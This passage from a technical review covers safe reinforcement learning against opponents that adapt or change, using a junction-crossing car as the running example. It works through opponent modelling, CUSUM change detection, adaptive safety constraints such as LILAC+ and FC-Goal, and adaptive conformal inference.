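| The full opponent model | 0.50 / 1.01 | 0.60 / 0.79 |
| The model without closeness to the ensemble | 0.67 / −0.92 | 0.76 / −0.60 |
| The model without imitation | −0.16 / 0.69 | 0.06 / 0.89 |
| The model without further learning | 0.52 / 1.07 | 0.48 / 0.25 |

The full model gained at least half of the possible adaptation and kept most or all of the ensemble's robustness. Staying close to the ensemble mattered most, since without this the ego agent was even easier to exploit than one trained directly against the first exploiter. Further learning greatly improved robustness for the ant but slightly reduced it for the swimmer, so its value is less clear.

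These results probably make the method look better than it is, because Shen and How chose the weights by hand after seeing its rewards against the same two exploiters. The second exploiter was only one attack, and an attacker that started from a different policy might have found other weaknesses. Unlike the poker methods, this one has no proven limit on the agent's losses.

In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) train language-model agents with penalties for exploitability, collusion risk and harm to others, which are subtracted from the reward. Like a hand-picked penalty on safety costs, these penalties discourage such outcomes but do not cap them.

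### Opponents known only from records

Sometimes an agent has to prepare for an opponent using only recordings of the opponent's play. The obvious method is to train a model to imitate the opponent, then train the agent to beat the model. But the agent may learn to steer the game into situations that the recordings do not cover, where the model's behaviour is little more than a guess.

Wu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Offline Policy Adaptation in Multi-Agent Games*, instead prepare the agent for every opponent that fits the data. If $\mu$ is a possible opponent policy and $C_D$ is the set of policies that agree with the recorded behaviour, the agent solves

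$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\mu \in C_D} J(\pi, \mu)$$

An agent can assume that its opponent will repeat its past behavior in recorded situations and do whatever is worst for the agent everywhere else. Suppose a poker player has often seen an opponent respond to small bets but never to large ones, and small bets earn 2 chips on average against the recorded responses. The player should keep to small bets if large ones would earn only 1 chip against the best possible reply, but can safely switch to large ones if they would still earn 3.

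Constrained Self-Play trains the agent together with a model of its opponent, which is rewarded for beating the agent but penalized for departing from recordings of the real opponent's play. In a simulated football game, an agent trained against a simple imitation of the opponent soon won more often against the imitation but did much worse against the real opponent. The agent trained with Constrained Self-Play improved against both.

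If the model matches the recorded behaviour exactly, the agent does at least as well against the real opponent as it did in training. With a small mismatch, the proven limit on the agent's shortfall can become very loose. For a discount factor of 0.99 and a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.001 between the model and the real opponent, the agent could fall short of the best worst-case result by up to 93 percent of the largest possible return. For the same divergence and a discount factor of 0.9, the limit is about 5 percent.

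The method also assumes that the opponent's policy is fixed. The poker player completely trusts its recordings of how the opponent responds to small bets, so it has no protection if those responses change. Shen and How's model is less exact in familiar situations, but it allows for an opponent that keeps changing in every situation. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) take a middle course for poker by trusting the opponent model more in situations with more data. This protects against having too few observations, but not against outdated ones.

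### The cost of being predictable

An opponent can exploit an agent by learning its habits. The *friend or foe* problem in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike et al., 2017) is a simple test of this. An agent enters a room and opens one of two identical boxes. An opponent decides which box is worth 50 points and which is worth −50.

In *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2019) used an opponent that estimates how often the agent chooses each of two boxes, giving more weight to recent choices. The opponent puts the good reward in the box it predicts the agent is less likely to open. An agent that always opens the same box therefore soon loses 50 points every time, while one that chooses at random averages zero.

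In a simplified version with no room to cross, Gallego and colleagues compared three learners. An ordinary learner that ignored the opponent averaged close to −20 points, because each time it learned to prefer one box, the opponent moved the reward to the other. A second learner predicted the opponent's next choice from roughly its last five choices, and averaged zero. A third, a *level-2* learner, modelled the opponent as an agent that was learning to predict the learner, and averaged around 40.

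The level-2 learner succeeded because the opponent was also predictable. Anyone who knows the opponent's rule can alternate between the boxes and find the good reward every time after the first. But a learner that alternates is also predictable, and a cleverer opponent could make it lose 50 points in every round. Unlike Shen and How, Gallego and colleagues did not train a new opponent against their finished learner, so its gain of 40 points does not measure how safe it was.

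A learner can also fail by overestimating its opponent. A level-3 learner beat a level-2 opponent but not a simpler level-1 opponent, because it expected more sophisticated behaviour. A learner that modelled both types of opponent and updated its belief about which one it faced did well against the level-1 opponent.

Choosing the wrong model of an opponent matters most when neither side will yield. In one version of the game of chicken, both players get 0 if both yield and −4 if neither does. If only one yields, it gets −2 and the other gets 1. A level-2 learner beat one adaptive opponent by holding firm until the opponent yielded. But when it played LOQA, an opponent-shaping method in the same family as LOLA, LOQA also held firm to teach its opponent to yield, and both got −4 in round after round.

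A learner that considered several types of opponent recognised that LOQA would not yield, so it gave way and got −2. This is the best result available against such an opponent and the most a player can guarantee in this game. In a repeated game, a learner can tolerate a few rounds at −4 while it works out which type it faces, but if −4 stands for a head-on collision, it has to recognise the type before it crashes.

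## Detecting change and revising the constraint

An agent needs evidence that others have changed before it can respond. When pedestrians react to a car's own margin, the designer knows when to expect a shift. But drivers may also change how they drive because of a new bypass, a holiday weekend or their experience with other cars, and then the ego car gets no warning.

### Five responses to a changing opponent

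Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort learning algorithms into five groups by how they deal with opponents that change. The simplest algorithms *ignore* change. Fictitious play, for example, responds to the average of all the opponent's past actions. If drivers refuse to yield in 2 percent of 1,000 encounters and then in 10 percent of the next 100, the overall average rises only to 2.7 percent. At the junction, a car using that average would estimate its collision risk per crossing at 0.0027 when the true risk is 0.01.

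Algorithms that *forget* discard old observations or give them less weight. If the car used only its last 100 encounters, its estimate would be about right. But a short record gives a noisy estimate, which is a serious problem when the car has to show that crossing is safe. With only 100 encounters in memory, the robust shield described earlier would never let the car cross, even if every driver had yielded.

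Some forgetting algorithms instead adjust how fast they learn. WoLF, short for "win or learn fast", learns quickly when it is doing badly and slowly when it is doing well. If doing badly means having collisions, the car learns faster only after the harm has started.

Other algorithms *respond to known types* of opponent. The belief-based filters for pedestrians and Segway riders work this way, and they fail when the real opponent matches none of these types. As a fallback, the M-Qubed algorithm switches to the strategy with the best worst-case outcome once its total losses pass a set limit. This limits losses in a repeated game, but a car can't wait for collisions before becoming careful.

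An agent can also learn a model of each new behaviour. RL-CD stores several models, uses whichever fits best, and starts a new one when none fits well. If the opponent returns to an old behaviour, the agent can reuse the old model. This would suit a junction with commuters by day and lorries by night. It works less well when changes are frequent, because the agent has no reliable model of each new behaviour at first and needs a cautious policy until it does.

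Agents in the last group *reason about the other's reasoning*, as the level-2 learner did in the game with two boxes. They might anticipate a change, but the designer has to specify the simple strategies their reasoning builds on.

The agent's own caution can also hide a change. A car that stops crossing after drivers repeatedly refuse to yield no longer finds out whether they would yield now. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues describe an algorithm, R-max#, that avoids this problem by retrying actions it has not taken recently, on the assumption that they may be highly rewarding. At a junction, that would mean crossing in front of drivers whose current behaviour is unknown, so it would be safer to watch how they treat other vehicles.

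### How long detection takes

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a standard test for detecting a change as observations arrive. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, describe how it works. The designer specifies the old behaviour and the new behaviour to look for. The test keeps a score $W$, which starts at zero and changes after each observation $x_n$:

$$W_n = \max\Big\{0,\; W_{n-1} + \ln\frac{f_1(x_n)}{f_0(x_n)}\Big\}$$

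Here $f_0(x_n)$ is the probability of the observation under the old behaviour, and $f_1(x_n)$ is its probability under the new one. The test raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Because the score can't fall below zero, a long period of good behaviour does not make the test slower to react.

Suppose refusals to yield rise from 2 to 10 percent, which raises the collision risk per crossing from 0.002, exactly the budget, to 0.01. Each refusal adds $\ln(0.10/0.02)$, or 1.61, to the score, and each time a driver yields, the score falls by 0.085. Before the change, the score tends to fall back towards zero. Afterwards it rises by an average of 0.084 per crossing, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the new behaviour from the old.

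If the designer will accept one false alarm per $m$ crossings on average, and $D$ is that divergence, the delay is roughly

$$\frac{\ln m}{D}$$

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the same theory to hallucination in language models, explains the detection delay intuitively. The test needs $\ln m$ units of evidence before it can raise an alarm, and each observation supplies $D$ units on average. With one false alarm per 1,000 crossings ($m = 1000$) and $D = 0.084$, the delay is $\ln(1000)/0.084$, or about 82 crossings. A car that keeps crossing during that time would have 0.82 collisions on average, while its budget allows 0.16.

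The formula becomes accurate only as false alarms become very rare, and here it overestimates the delay. A threshold of $\ln 1000$ gives a delay of about 78 crossings, but with fewer than one false alarm per 30,000 crossings. A lower threshold, which gives one false alarm per 1,000 crossings, cuts the delay to about 38 crossings. The expected number of collisions is then 0.38, against a budget of 0.08.

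A better test can't remove this delay. Halme and Koivunen report that CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case average delay for its rate of false alarms, provided the designer knows both the old and the new behaviour. The designer can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms, and each tenfold increase shortens it by about 27 crossings, according to the formula. At the original junction, a false alarm only makes the car wait unnecessarily, so a designer should tolerate many of them, but waiting unnecessarily is itself dangerous when a lorry is close behind.

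Small changes can do more harm than large ones because they take longer to detect. If refusals rise from 2 to 4 percent, each crossing provides about a tenth as much evidence of the change as it would if they rose to 10 percent, so a test designed for the smaller change takes about ten times as long to reach the same threshold. The extra risk per crossing is a quarter as large, but it lasts for about ten times as many crossings, so the expected number of extra collisions before the alarm is about two and a half times as high.

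The designer also has to guess the size of the change. If the test is designed to detect a rise to 10 percent but refusals rise to only 5 percent, the score stays almost flat on average. Only a chance run of refusals will then trigger the alarm, even though the collision risk is two and a half times the budget.

A car that crosses half as often takes twice as long to collect the same evidence, so crossing less often does not by itself reduce the expected number of collisions before the alarm. It would do better to collect evidence without crossing, or to share records with other cars. If ten cars pool their records and drivers have changed everywhere, the expected 0.38 collisions is the total for all ten cars rather than for each. If drivers have changed at only one junction, however, records from elsewhere will hide the change.

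### Constraints that follow the traffic

After detecting a change, an agent still needs a constraint that suits the new behaviour. A shield that revises itself as data arrive may still be unable to track change. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) estimates unknown transition probabilities during training and recalculates the shield as the estimates improve. The shield can start cautiously and permit more as its confidence intervals narrow. But the method assumes that the true probabilities stay the same. If drivers change their behaviour after thousands of observations, the intervals will be narrow and wrong, and the shield will be at its most permissive.

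*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, May 2026) proposed LILAC+, a safety layer that changes its constraints with the driving conditions. It represents these conditions as a *context* made up of traffic density, how aggressively others drive, and sensor noise. It forecasts the next contexts from counts of how often each context has followed another, with a bias toward the current context continuing.

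LILAC+ uses the forecast to set three constraints:

- The first sets limits for the expected conditions, such as the minimum gap to the car in front and the minimum time to a collision. Dense or aggressive traffic can call for larger gaps.
- The second compares how fast the context will change with how fast the agent can adapt. The estimate of the agent's speed comes from the largest recent change it handled without an emergency fallback. If the forecast change is faster, the limits tighten.
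- The third divides the remaining safety budget among the remaining steps.

The cost allowed at the next step is

$$\tau = \frac{B}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{1 + w_1 R + w_2 \max(0, \rho - 1)}$$

where $B$ is the remaining budget, $N$ the number of steps left, $R$ the predicted risk and $\rho$ the speed of the forecast change divided by the agent's speed of adaptation. The weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ set how strongly the limit reacts. With a budget of 10 and 100 steps left, the basic allowance is 0.1 per step. If $w_1 R$ is 1 and the agent can keep up with the change, the allowance falls to 0.05. The agent may take an action only if it meets all three constraints. Otherwise, the safety layer replaces it.

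Tomashevskiy tested LILAC+ on a simulated car merging onto a motorway, with strong changes in the context. Without constraints, the car averaged 165.10 time steps with a safety violation. Fixed constraints reduced this to 4.76, and LILAC+ to 1.55. The reward was 177.56 without constraints, 119.48 with fixed constraints and 109.70 with LILAC+. Most of the reduction in violations came from having any constraint. Adapting the constraints removed about two thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by another 8 percent.

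The car with fixed constraints had more violations than the car with LILAC+, even though it kept more clearance overall. This suggests that the LILAC+ car was cautious at better moments, though a stricter fixed constraint might have achieved some of the same improvement.

The test left out the hardest part of the problem, which is working out whether drivers have become more aggressive. The detector read the current context directly from the simulator, so it avoided most of the delay a real car would face. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that wrong estimates can produce the wrong constraints, especially after abrupt or unfamiliar changes.

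In September 2026, *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* addressed this part of the problem with a method called FC-Goal. At the start of each episode, a neural network uses a short stretch of driving to summarise the context as a list of numbers. A second network forecasts the contexts of at least ten future episodes, and conformal prediction puts a region around each forecast to allow for error.

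The method then predicts a deliberately low value for the car's future clearance, which is the distance to the nearest vehicle minus a safe distance that grows with speed. It simulates several sequences of actions and keeps those whose predicted clearance stays above a small margin, even in the most dangerous context it finds within the region. The car follows the remaining sequence that makes the best progress. If none remain, the car takes a cautious action, such as braking in its lane.

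If the true context lies outside the region with probability at most $\alpha$, and the clearance at any one step is lower than predicted with probability at most $q$, the car keeps its margin for $n$ steps with probability at least

$$1 - \alpha - nq$$

With $\alpha = 0.05$, $q = 0.01$ and ten steps, this guarantees only 85 percent. Setting $\alpha = 0.001$ and $q = 0.0001$ would raise it to 99.8 percent, but the conformal region would then need at least 999 past episodes, and the clearance predictor would have to accurately predict events that happen once in 10,000 steps. The guarantee holds only if some sequence of actions qualifies, so it does not cover the fallback.

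The main test used the same merging task, with two learning algorithms and three training runs of each. After each episode, the context stayed the same with a set probability. As that probability fell from 100 to 50 percent, the collision rate without the safety layer rose from about 5.5 percent to 19.1 percent for one algorithm and 16.6 percent for the other. With the safety layer, the collision rate stayed below 1 percent throughout. The table compares versions of the method at a 70 percent probability of the context staying the same.

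| Version | Collision rate | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed constraint | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Constraint adapted to the context, without a forecast | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| Forecast added, without the conformal region | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| Full method | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Adapting to the context reduced collisions much more than forecasting did. The conformal region also made a larger difference than the forecast, so allowing for error seems to have mattered more than predicting the future. The full method earned the highest reward.

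The paper reports similar reductions on three other road layouts, including one from 6.18 to 0.49 percent at an intersection. But its highway figures are identical to the average of the detailed merging results, so the labels in that comparison may be wrong.

In both studies, the change came from settings the experimenter controlled, not from drivers learning from the ego car. The results are most relevant to traffic that varies with the time of day or the mix of drivers. FC-Goal also assumes that the context stays fixed within an episode and changes predictably between episodes, so it does not cover a driver whose behavior changes during a merge.

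The forecast could also fail if the agent's own policy changes how others behave. If drivers become more aggressive because the car leaves larger gaps, a method that responds with still larger gaps will encourage more aggression. A useful test would let the other drivers keep learning while the safety layer is active.

### Adaptive conformal inference

A car can also adjust its margin without forecasting or deciding whether a change has occurred. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, widen the margin after each miss and narrow it after each success. Let $\alpha$ be the share of misses the designer will accept, and $\alpha_t$ the miss rate that the method uses to calculate the margin at encounter $t$. A lower $\alpha_t$ gives a wider margin. The update is

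$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \eta(\alpha - e_t)$$

where $e_t$ is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.005$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005.

The share of misses approaches 10 percent in the long run, however the other agents behave. If $\alpha_t$ falls below zero, the margin becomes unlimited, so the next encounter can't be a miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. A similar limit stops it from rising far above 1. Misses beyond the accepted share lower $\alpha_t$, and because its range is limited, so is the number of these extra misses. If $\alpha_t$ starts at 0.1, the number of misses in $T$ encounters cannot exceed $0.1T + 21$. That is at most 12.1 percent of 1,000 encounters and 10.2 percent of 10,000.

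This guarantee does not assume exchangeability, so it still holds when the others' policies change. But it allows 23 misses in a row at the start before the margin becomes unlimited. Successes raise $\alpha_t$, which allows an even longer run of misses. After 800 successes in a row, $\alpha_t$ is 0.5, and the next 112 encounters could all be misses. Long runs of misses are most likely just after drivers change their policies, when the old margins are too small.

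A larger step size shortens the runs. With $\eta = 0.05$, the margin becomes unlimited after three misses from the same starting point. But it then stays unlimited for seven encounters, and a car that has to stay outside an unlimited margin can't move.

The method can also meet its target exactly while missing every dangerous encounter. Suppose a driver repeatedly behaves predictably nine times and then cuts in on the tenth. With the smaller step size, the nine successes raise $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045 and the miss lowers it by 0.0045, so the margin is the same size each time the driver cuts in.

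Better predictions do not change what the guarantee covers. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) revises past errors to adapt faster, and keeps the same long-run guarantee because the update depends only on the sequence of hits and misses. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) bounds the error over shorter periods, provided the chance of a miss varies smoothly with the margin setting. The designer does not need to know in advance how fast behaviour will change. The shorter-period bound protects better against long runs of misses, but an average over even 50 encounters can look acceptable when the car was in danger in five of them.
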